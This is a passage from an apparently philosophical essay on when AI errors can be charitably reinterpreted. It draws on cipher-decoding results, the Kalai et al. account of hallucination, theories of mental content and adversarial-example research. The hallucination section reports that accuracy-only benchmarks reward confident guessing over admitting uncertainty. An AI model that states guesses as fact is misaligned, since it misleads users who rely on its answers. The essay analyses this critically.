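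The first term measures how well a candidate message fits the scrambled letters, and the second measures how likely the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, only one candidate would fit, and the second term would not matter. When a model decodes imperfectly, several candidates remain, and the second term favors the likelier ones. Suppose the scrambled last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their …" has a fit of 0.9 with "owl" and 0.05 with "own", but "own" is 200 times as likely to end the sentence. Multiplying the two terms gives relative scores of 10 for "own" and 0.9 for "owl", so the model would choose "own".

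The figures are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own" when the correct word was "owl". It also turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". McCoy's team had replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 both gave the ordinary word more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence than a low score would be, because the theory predicted which wrong answer the models would give.

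In the main cipher test, with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of sentences whose words the team had replaced and shuffled. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how common the cipher was. On ordinary sentences, it scored 82 per cent with a shift of one and 76 per cent with a shift of three. A person who could manage those would have no trouble with a shift of two, but GPT-4 scored 2 per cent on that shift, which is rare on the internet.

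Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in a large sample of web text, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent on sorting into the first and 32 per cent on the second. Ascending and descending order are mentioned at much closer rates, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent on sorting numbers into them. If sorting backwards were simply harder, its scores on sorting numbers should have shown a similar gap.

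The theory also explains GPT-4's errors on ciphers it could barely decode. The less information the model can extract from the scrambled letters, the more its answer should depend on how likely the output text is. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Its answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 68.4 single-letter changes, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13.

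Some results did not fit the theory. GPT-4 did worse on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of one or three, although 13 is by far the most common shift online. It also decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attributed this second error to a different weakness, in which words from the instructions leak into the answer. An analyst could save the theory by counting "decryption" as likely in a conversation about ciphers, but the theory would predict less with each such adjustment.

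Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. It did much better than the earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to use more hidden reasoning on the unlikely messages. The difference between common and rare tasks largely disappeared, but came back when the team made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1-preview to sort words that all began with "i".

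The remaining bias may arise because written-out reasoning is itself generated text and tends towards likely wording. To support this, McCoy and colleagues cite *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), an experiment on single enciphered words. Because o1-preview is now two years old, its scores are a poor guide to how strong the bias is in current reasoning models.

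McCoy and colleagues say the o1-preview results fit their approach, since training for reasoning explains the improvement and training on text explains the bias that remains. But almost any score between GPT-4's and a perfect one would also have fit. The remaining errors are better evidence, because they still occurred where the approach predicted.

The user had asked for an exact decoding, so "own" was a good guess only for a system that was bad at shifting letters. People reading bad handwriting also use the rest of the sentence to guess a word, and they are usually right to. Doing the same lets a model correct typing mistakes. But this explanation makes the answer reasonable only by assuming a limitation, and someone choosing a program to decode messages would care mainly about that limitation.

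### Guessing as the best policy

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." It answered 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month first), 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

The paper explains such errors in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so producing them is at least as hard as sorting them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate of mistakes in sorting. The bound is close to twice when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.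 Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. They also follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text was true.

Even so, a finished model could say "I don't know" instead of naming a date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, uses this point to reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The second stage of the explanation therefore addresses why later training has not taught models to abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

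Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − (1 − p)c

points from answering. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty at c = t/(1 − t). Answering then beats abstaining when p > (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which reduces to p > t. A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent needs 3 (the paper prints 2, a slip), and 90 per cent needs 9. With no penalty, t is zero, and answering pays whenever there is any chance of being right.

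A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right. Under the usual scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns an average of 1/365 of a point more than "I don't know". A penalty of just over 1/364 of a point for wrong dates would remove this small advantage. Without a penalty, over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

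Some confident errors come from limits on computation and have little to do with how tests are scored. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering "2" or "3" in each of ten attempts. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task. Language models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right.

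Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. Little criticism has been published. Abbott responded to OpenAI's summary with "I don't buy it" in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*.

The derivation is sound, but it shows only that guessing is the best policy under a certain scoring rule, not that models guess because of that rule. Test scores rarely adjust a model's weights directly. They mostly influence which training methods and model versions developers keep. Pretraining also offers a simpler explanation of the birthday answers, since a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will produce a date when someone asks for one. To show that the tests matter, researchers would have to change the scoring and see whether the guessing changes.

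*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training several models with a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that training rewards can shape how much a model guesses. It is weaker evidence about the influence of public leaderboards, which is less direct.

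### Whose reason it is

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes hallucination under this kind of scoring as "a sort of 'rational' strategy". The scare quotes are appropriate because a system can follow a rational strategy without having any reason for following it.

Dennett called the reason behind such a strategy a free-floating rationale. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. Natural selection favoured the behaviour for that reason, but the chick doesn't know the reason and doesn't need to. McCoy and colleagues give a human example without using Dennett's term. People crave fatty food because fat was scarce and valuable when the craving evolved, but someone who eats a doughnut is not trying to survive a famine.

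A high score on a test could be a free-floating rationale in the same way. It may explain why developers ended up with a model that guesses, even if nothing in the model represents scores, penalties or its own chance of being right. The charitable claim requires that the model gave its answer because of the aim attributed to it. Showing that training rewarded such answers does not establish that the model had this reason.

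Suppose two students have only ever taken exams with no penalty for wrong answers, and both guess whenever they are stuck. One guesses because she has read the rules and worked out that a guess can't hurt. The other has simply learned never to leave a blank. When they sit an exam that deducts points for mistakes, as the American SAT once did, the first student starts leaving blanks, while the second keeps guessing and loses marks. Their earlier papers might have been identical, so only the change in rules shows which student had been guessing because it couldn't hurt.

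The equivalent experiment with a model keeps its weights fixed and changes only the stakes stated in the question. Retraining with a different reward, as in the experiment on abstention, shows how the habit arises, but not whether the trained model takes the stakes into account. To test that, researchers can ask the same questions repeatedly and state a different penalty for mistakes each time. A model that guesses because guessing raises its expected score should answer nearly everything when there is no penalty. As the penalty rises, it should first stop giving the answers it is least likely to get right. At a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, at least nine in ten of its answers should be right.

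Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and they say in the 2025 paper that existing models may or may not have it. The code for the *Nature* version, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, sets up a related test that asks four leading models 4,326 factual questions under different instructions about abstaining.

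A scoring rule that is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training would also help. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and "I don't know" earns 0.3 points. Answering then gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 30 per cent. A model that had only learned to be cautious at the word "penalty" would not be expected to change its behaviour at that threshold.

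Simple instructions to abstain reveal less about why a model guesses. In a small test of 50 questions on two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction alone stopped them from answering when they should have abstained, so their guessing was evidently not a fixed habit. But a model can obey such an instruction without weighing whether to guess, so its obedience doesn't show that its earlier guesses were attempts to score points.

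DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers look more like the second student's. The question asked for a date only if the model knew it, so guessing was the wrong policy, but the model guessed anyway. Three answers from one model are not much evidence, and it may have treated "if you know" as politeness. Still, the answers don't support the idea that it was weighing its chances.

The cipher errors are better candidates for errors the model had its own reason to make. McCoy's team changed one word of a message to something implausible, kept the cipher and instructions the same, and found that the models tended to restore the plausible word. So the sentence's plausibility was affecting the answer at the time, as well as explaining how training had shaped the model. Plausibility was also good evidence during training, because the likelier word usually did come next. GPT-4 need not represent the fact that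 its training rewarded likely text, just as the person eating a doughnut need not know about famines. Tests on GPT-4's internals would be needed to tell whether it weighed the letters against the sentence or reached "own" in some other way. McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it carries out the calculation in Bayes' rule.

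## Redescribing a mistake as the correct use of another category

An explanation based on the training task still leaves the answer wrong. GPT-4 may have had good grounds for "own", but the word in the message was "owl". Some charitable explanations go further and reinterpret the answer so that it is correct. If a network fails to label a stop sign with stickers on it as "stop sign", an interpreter can reply that the network's label always stood for another category, which includes most stop signs but not this one, and that the network applied it correctly. *Making AI Intelligible* considers a stop-sign detector that people could redescribe in this way. Davidson's listener does something similar when he concludes that his friend uses "yawl" for ketches.

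### A detector of costly defaults

The most persuasive example in *Making AI Intelligible* is a system that assesses loans. It starts out detecting borrowers who will default, and its trainers then retrain it to avoid costly defaults. Afterwards it makes more mistakes as a detector of defaults but, the book argues, no more mistakes as a detector of costly defaults. On this view, the retraining changed what the system's output stands for rather than making the system worse at its work.

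The two descriptions can give very different counts of mistakes, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 borrowers, 100 will default, 20 of them on large loans. Before retraining, the system flags 90 of the defaulters and 20 people who would have repaid, so it makes 30 mistakes. After retraining, it flags 23 people: 18 who will default on large loans, one who will default on a small loan, and four who would have repaid. As a detector of defaults, it now misses 81 people and raises four false alarms, which makes 85 mistakes. As a detector of costly defaults, those on large loans, it misses two people and raises five false alarms, which makes seven.

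Redescription is reasonable here because the interpreter has evidence for the new category besides the errors it removes. If she had known about the retraining before seeing any decisions, she would have expected the system to let small defaults through. The new category also doesn't remove every error, since the decisions about the four people who would have repaid are mistakes on either description.

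The book also discusses an objection to inferring what an output means from the goal that shaped it. In its example, a financial adviser's whole job is to make her clients richer. When she tells a client that a company will go bankrupt, she is still talking about the company. If the company survives, she was wrong, even if the client did well by selling the shares.

The loan system could be like the adviser: it may still distinguish everyone who will default from everyone who will repay, but have learned to flag only the defaults that cost a lot. Similarly, a doctor who mentions only the illnesses worth treating still means the same thing by "ill". The list of 23 people can't show whether the system does this or has learned a different category, because it would flag the same people in both cases. Researchers would have to check whether the system internally processes people who will default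 on small amounts differently from people who will repay.

### A category for every record

An interpreter who does not ask for independent evidence can always find a category under which a system's answers are correct. Suppose a network classifies each of ten pictures as showing a stop sign or not.

| Picture | What it shows | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign at noon | Yes |
| 2 | Stop sign at dusk | Yes |
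| 3 | Stop sign in rain | Yes |
| 4 | Stop sign almost hidden under white stickers | No |
| 5 | Stop sign seen from close up | Yes |
| 6 | White speed-limit sign | No |
| 7 | Blue parking sign | No |
| 8 | Red balloon | Yes |
| 9 | Tree | No |
| 10 | Grey van | No |

A network meant to detect stop signs classifies eight of ten pictures correctly and gets pictures 4 and 8 wrong. If we define a "zop" as any of pictures 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which are the ones the network labeled as stop signs, then it classifies all ten correctly as a zop detector.

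This perfect score is no achievement, because the same trick works for all 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, including answers chosen by tossing a coin. The score doesn't help with new pictures either. Picture 11 is not a zop by definition, but the category "picture 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 11" fits the record just as well. For each of the eight possible combinations of answers for three new pictures, some list matches both that combination and the first ten answers. The record gives no reason to prefer any of these lists.

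The category of things that are mostly red also fits all ten answers, but it predicts how the network will answer for new pictures. If picture 11 shows a red door and picture 12 shows a stop sign caked in snow, the network should answer yes to the door and no to the sign. If it does the opposite, the interpreter has to give up the category.

Few people would seriously propose a bare list. The harder cases are categories that sound like something a person might care about, such as "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator", which *Making AI Intelligible* discusses. If a loan system marks every bitcoin speculator as high risk, including the safe ones, this category turns its mistakes about the safe ones into correct answers. Unlike "zop", the category also lets an interpreter predict what the system will do with the next speculator. But she can make the same prediction by saying that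 the system detects high risk and is wrong about safe speculators, so she needs another reason to choose between the two descriptions.

### Horses, sums, emeralds and coins

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone raised it about neural networks, and Jerry Fodor's version concerns what a thought is about. *Covariance II* sets out what Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. The symbol "horse" would stand for horses because horses cause it, but a cow on a dark night can cause it too. Most people would say that someone who thinks "horse" on seeing the cow has made a mistake. On the crude theory, the cow is one of the symbol's causes, so the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night" and the thought is true.

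The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this "disjunction problem" to a 1984 paper by Fodor and describes a variant that closely fits image classifiers. A dog causes the thought "dog" through a pattern of light on the retina, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the pattern. Similarly, a gibbon in a photograph raises GoogLeNet's gibbon score only through patterns in the pixels, so an interpreter can read the label as standing for either the gibbon or the patterns.

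Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about rules. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she had always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125 to this question. Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry and we infer their rule from their dispositions, we have to conclude that they are correctly following some other rule, when really they are adding badly. He thought a machine would not settle the question either, because machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended.

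In a simple version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about evidence, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), something is "grue" if people have observed it and it is green, or if they have not observed it and it is blue. Every green emerald found so far is therefore grue. These emeralds seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green", although the two claims imply different colors for every emerald still in the ground.

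Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* describes one popular answer to Goodman's puzzle, which is that a green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but not grue. Titelbaum (2010) argues more broadly in *Not Enough There There* that evidence alone does not contain enough information to substantively favour some conclusions over others. If he is right, we cannot tell from the ten answers about stop signs alone that the network detects red things and not zops. Something else has to make red things the better candidate. Buckner applies Goodman's puzzle to adversarial examples.

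Dennett's example is a drinks machine built in the United States to detect quarters. It makes a mistake when it accepts a metal slug of the same size and weight. Someone then ships it to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard drinks machines cannot tell the two coins apart.

According to Dennett, the machine's job determines whether it is wrong to accept a quarter-balboa. If the holder of the Pepsi franchise in Panama chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, accepting them is correct from the first coin, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. If the same machine arrived by accident, with nothing inside it changed, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing in particular until somebody puts the machine to use.

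Dennett believed that people's thoughts work the same way, with natural selection in place of the franchise holder. He held that when two interpretations of a person are equally good, no further fact decides between them. Fodor believed there is such a fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his long defence of real mental content against Dennett and Davidson. Fodor dismissed the drinks machine as irrelevant because its states get whatever meaning they have only from the people who use it.

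This is harder to say of a trained network. People chose GoogLeNet's labels and training photographs, but not the features it learned. Fred Dretske agreed with Fodor that ordinary machines have no meanings of their own, but thought a machine could in principle acquire them by learning.

### What could settle the category

Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to answer this by appealing to a state's function. On Millikan's account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts both pump and thump, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. A state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it, so functions allow for mistakes. Training could give a network's outputs functions in a similar way, since it keeps the changes that bring answers closer to the labels. GoogLeNet's gibbon output would then have the function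 of indicating gibbons, and it failed to perform that function on the altered panda image.

A record of past success can fit more than one function, however. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the possibility that natural selection favoured the frog's eye for locating black dots, which got the frog fed because flies look like black dots. If so, the eye makes no mistake when the frog snaps at a lead pellet, because it has located a black dot. GoogLeNet's training likewise rewarded finding gibbons and finding certain pixel patterns, because the two appeared together in the training photographs.

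Millikan would say that the frog's job is to detect flies, since dots that were not food never helped a frog survive. By the same argument, the network's job would be to match the label, since training did not reward it for responding to a pattern that appeared without the label. The network's own standard is then very close to the target standard, so redescription can excuse an error only where the training labels differ from the ones people would now give, as they might for a toy pistol.

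Fodor also objected to Dretske's version, in which a state gets its function during learning and can be mistaken only afterwards. He asked what marks the end of learning. For GoogLeNet the end is clear enough, since its makers stopped changing the weights. Systems that keep learning are more difficult. *Making AI Intelligible* discusses a cancer detector whose behaviour changes over time. It might be getting better at detecting cancer, have begun to detect something deeper, or have stopped working properly. An interpreter who sees only that some of its answers have changed may not know which has happened. The loan system is easier because its trainers deliberately changed its goal, much as the franchise holder gave the drinks machine a new function.

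David Lewis proposed in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some categories are better candidates for meaning than others. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. When several interpretations fit what someone says and does, Lewis favoured the one with the most natural categories, so people mean plus rather than quus by "plus". *Making AI Intelligible* includes a preference for the simplest property, which has a similar effect. In one example, a loan system learns from data with three mislabelled applicants, A, B and C. The category "high risk or one of A, B and C" fits all the training labels, but a preference for simplicity favours "high risk".

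This preference gets rid of lists and of exceptions for particular cases, but it helps much less in choosing between a gibbon and a pattern of pixels. Goodman pointed out that simplicity depends on vocabulary, since someone who grew up with the word "grue" would need a complicated definition to explain "green". Lewis thought naturalness was a fact about the world and did not depend on anyone's words, but even then it is unclear whether a pixel pattern is less natural than a loan default, which exists only because people make contracts. A pattern that would take pages to describe in English might be a short calculation for the network. If "natural" means easy for people to grasp, the preference rules out the charitable reading before anyone has looked at the evidence, because it excludes every alien category, meaning one that a model applies consistently but that people do not use and may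 be unable to perceive.

Causal history might settle what an output stands for where simplicity cannot. Kripke argued that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, even if later speakers have false beliefs about that thing. *Making AI Intelligible* adapts this idea to AI, so that an output's causal origins determine what it stands for. If GoogLeNet's gibbon output traces back to photographs of gibbons, it stands for gibbons no matter how many pandas the network later mislabels as gibbons.

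But pixel patterns are part of the same history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have no agreed way to separate the causes that give a thought its content from its other causes. Under one proposal, only causes that operate in normal conditions give a thought its content. People mistake foxes for dogs in poor light or at a distance, so foxes are not part of what "dog" means. If someone confused the two in good light as well, her thought might be about the whole dog family and not just dogs.

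The proposal gives sensible results for both machines. The retrained loan system accepts small defaults on ordinary applications, which suggests that its category has changed. GoogLeNet labeled the picture a gibbon only after researchers altered it, which suggests a mistake. But the proposal does not explain why "dog" refers to dogs rather than to patterns on the retina, because those patterns are also present in good light. Someone also has to decide what counts as normal for a network. The obvious choice is pictures like those it was trained on, but this assumes from the start that altered pictures do not count.

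A historical theory also has odd consequences. Artiga (2012) discusses Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that a bolt of lightning creates by chance. Swampman behaves like the original but has no history, so theories like Millikan's and David Papineau's imply that his thoughts are not about anything. Likewise, if a random process happened to write out a perfect copy of GoogLeNet's weights, the resulting network would give the same answers but could not be wrong about the panda. Artiga explains that Jesse Prinz tried to avoid the problem by asking what would cause a thought in nearby possible situations. The problem is less pressing for real networks, which do have histories, but it is a good reason to consider what a system would do as well as how it came about.

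Success on new cases is the most practical constraint. An interpreter states the category, then checks whether it predicts answers that she did not use to find it. "Mostly red" could pass this test, unlike a list of ten old pictures. As Kripke and Goodman would recognise, any finite set of new cases leaves rival categories that agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. More seriously, the interpreter can take "gibbon" to mean whatever GoogLeNet labels "gibbon", a category that passes every test automatically. With a copy of the weights, she can work out which pictures belong to it and predict every answer correctly, including the one about the altered panda.

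A system's training history and its behavior in new cases can also support different interpretations. *Making AI Intelligible* considers systems that had the same training but give different answers in new cases. Suppose two such diagnostic systems examine the same patient, and one answers "cancer" while the other answers "no cancer". If their shared history fixes what they mean, one of them is wrong. If each means whatever best predicts its own answers, both may be right about different conditions, so their answers need not conflict. The patient's doctor has good reason to prefer the historical reading, because she wants to know whether the patient has cancer.

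Even together, these constraints are unlikely to pick out exactly one category. A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* points out that the causal and functional relations connecting a thought with cows also connect it with stages of cows and with undetached parts of cows. An interpreter of a loan system can tolerate that vagueness because it doesn't change which decisions count as mistakes. She only has to choose between categories that differ on whether the decision she is explaining was a mistake. The system's training should give her a reason to expect the category she chooses, and the category should predict answers she has not yet seen. The costly-default reading has the first kind of support, and further loan decisions could provide the second.

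### Being wrong by its own lights

The costly-default reading also allows the system to be wrong by its own standard. In the invented figures, flagging the four people who would have repaid is an error by both the bank's old standard, defaults, and the system's new one, costly defaults. Flagging the small defaulter is an error only by the new standard, so bank staff who were still counting defaults would record it as a success.

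Function and causal history both allow for such errors, because they fix the category before the system gives its next answer. But when people assign the function, the system's own standard may just be theirs. Naturalness usually allows for errors too, since a simple category is unlikely to fit every odd answer. Success on new cases does not allow for them by itself, because the interpreter can redraw the category to include each surprising answer, until the category only describes the system's behaviour.

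An interpreter who redescribes every mistake as the correct use of another category has stopped interpreting the network. Calling an answer correct adds information only if the network could have given an incorrect one. If "gibbon" stands for whatever GoogLeNet labels "gibbon", then "it applied its category correctly" means only that it gave the answer it gave. The category cannot be the network's reason for the answer either, because the picture belongs to the category only as a result of the answer. A network that could not be wrong about anything would give an interpreter no better grounds for attributing beliefs than a speaker who seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, and Davidson thought that such a speaker would give her none.

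Someone might reply that many useful signs are never false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that smoke naturally means fire only where there is a fire, so smoke cannot mean fire falsely. GoogLeNet's gibbon score might naturally mean that a certain calculation on the pixels gave a high result. It did for the altered panda, so the score carried accurate information, and the people who took it to be about gibbons made the mistake.

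This is a legitimate way to describe the network, and an engineer might well prefer it. But it treats the network's answer as neither right nor wrong, just as smoke is neither right nor wrong about fire. The charitable interpreter wanted to show that the answer was correct or reasonable, and this description rules that out along with error.

One could also say that the demand for error is a human requirement that need not apply to machines. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that what gives an AI system's outputs their meaning will be alien to some extent, but they also ask when it becomes too alien. It seems too alien when it removes the difference between correct and incorrect answers. The category itself can be as strange as the evidence requires. But if GoogLeNet's label stands for a pattern that no person can see, there should be possible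 pictures where the pattern is present and the network misses it, or where it is absent and the network answers "gibbon" anyway.

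## Evidence that adversarial examples carry real information

A good candidate for such a pattern would be one that accompanies gibbons in unaltered photographs. An interpreter could look for it without relying on the network's answer about the panda, and the network could miss it in some pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that common photograph datasets contain many such patterns and that adversarial examples can work by changing them. The charitable reading of adversarial errors largely grew out of that paper.

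Earlier researchers had mostly treated these errors as aberrations caused by the huge number of values in a picture or by chance fluctuations in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that training usually rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that improves it. A tail or a pair of ears, they wrote, is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

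### Useful features and robust features

In their definitions, a picture x has a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Let +1 be panda and −1 be gibbon. A feature f is any calculation that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. For convenience, every feature has an average of zero over all the pictures, and its square has an average of one. A feature is ρ-useful if

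E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures and labels. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for pandas and negative for gibbons.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if it still tends to point the right way after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ from a set Δ(x) of permitted small changes:

E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

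Here "inf" means the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an opponent can alter a picture so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

Suppose a classifier adds up its features and labels an image "panda" if the total is positive. For a typical panda, one strong feature contributes 1 and a hundred weak ones contribute 0.05 each, so the total is 1 + 5 = 6. An opponent then lowers every feature by 0.12. The strong feature still contributes 0.88, but each weak one now contributes −0.07. The total is 0.88 − 7 = −6.12, and the classifier outputs "gibbon". If the opponent can change each feature by at most 0.12, only the strong feature is robustly useful.

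Goodfellow's team had already pointed out that many small changes can add up to a large one. Ilyas and colleagues added that the classifier gives weight to the weak features because they help to predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also analyses a simple problem in which the measurements for each class form a bell-shaped cloud. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate rule weights each one by its average divided by its variance. For example, one measurement might average +1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, with a variance of 1, while another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. Both separate the animals equally well, because their averages lie one standard deviation from zero. Their weights are 1 and 10, so a typical panda scores 1 + 1 = 2. If an attacker lowers both measurements by 0.2, the score falls to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and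 the answer changes to "gibbon".

A statistician who wanted the most accurate rule for unaltered pictures would choose these weights. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first measurement and two standard deviations in the second. The rule looks fragile because people count the two changes as equally small. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because people decide which changes are small.

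### Training without the invisible patterns, and with little else

If the theory is right, a network trained on pictures without non-robust features should be harder to fool. Nobody can delete these features directly from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a second network as a filter. They trained this network robustly. At each step, they found the most damaging small change to each picture, then adjusted the weights so that the network classified the altered picture correctly. This forced the network to rely mainly on robust features.

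They then rebuilt the training set of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and frogs. They started each new picture from a random training photograph and adjusted it until the robust network's final layer of features responded to it in nearly the same way as to a second photograph. They gave the new picture the second photograph's label, then trained a new network on the rebuilt set in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the process with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

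| How the network was trained | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under a small attack (size 0.25) | Accuracy under a larger attack (size 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robust training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
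| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on pictures filtered through the robust network kept more than half its accuracy under the small attack, although its training included no attacks. Changing only the pictures made the network harder to fool, so the weakness cannot come entirely from the training method. Robust training on the original photographs also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than four points, as one would expect if it stopped the network from using helpful patterns.

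This result is less secure than it first looked. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on similar rebuilt pictures with AutoAttack, a stronger method. Such a network got only 12.37 per cent of pictures right when the attack could change every value in a picture by up to 4/255. They concluded that filtering the data is not enough to make a network robust, and that the model also contributes to the weakness.

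The other main experiment bears more directly on whether a wrong answer can have a reason. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then chose a new class for each training photograph. They altered each photograph very slightly until the network gave the new class, and relabeled it to match. Then they trained a new network on only the altered photographs and their new labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their original labels.

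To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. In one version, the new labels were random. In the other, each image got the label of the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The experimenters ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with its animals sorted into nine groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
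|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels moved one place | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A network that learned from the visible shapes would have learned to call cats "deer" and would have got nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. Guessing would have got one in ten CIFAR-10 photographs right, but this network got more than four in ten right. It must have learned "deer" from something in the slight alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of deer.

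The label "deer" on an altered cat is therefore wrong about the animal but fits a pattern that helps identify deer. This is more than a redescription of the first network's mistakes, because the pattern also helped a second network classify unaltered test photographs. An interpreter who had invented a category to fit those mistakes would have no reason to expect this result.

The version with random labels is weaker evidence, because an attack that pushes a picture towards "deer" may also add a faint trace of the features people use to recognise deer. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a simple classifier on only ten robust features, meaning features that survive small changes to the picture. With the random labels, it got 23.5 per cent of ordinary photographs right, so some of the accuracy in that version comes from robust features. With the labels moved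 one place, it got 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no sign of leaked robust features in that version and thought it plausible that non-robust ones accounted for most of the accuracy.

The theory also explains why one altered picture often fools several networks. If a pattern is common in photographs of deer, networks trained on different samples of photographs are likely to learn it, and an attack that adds the pattern will affect them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the altered pictures with moved labels. Designs that learned more from those pictures also tended to be fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

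### Lessons from the first network

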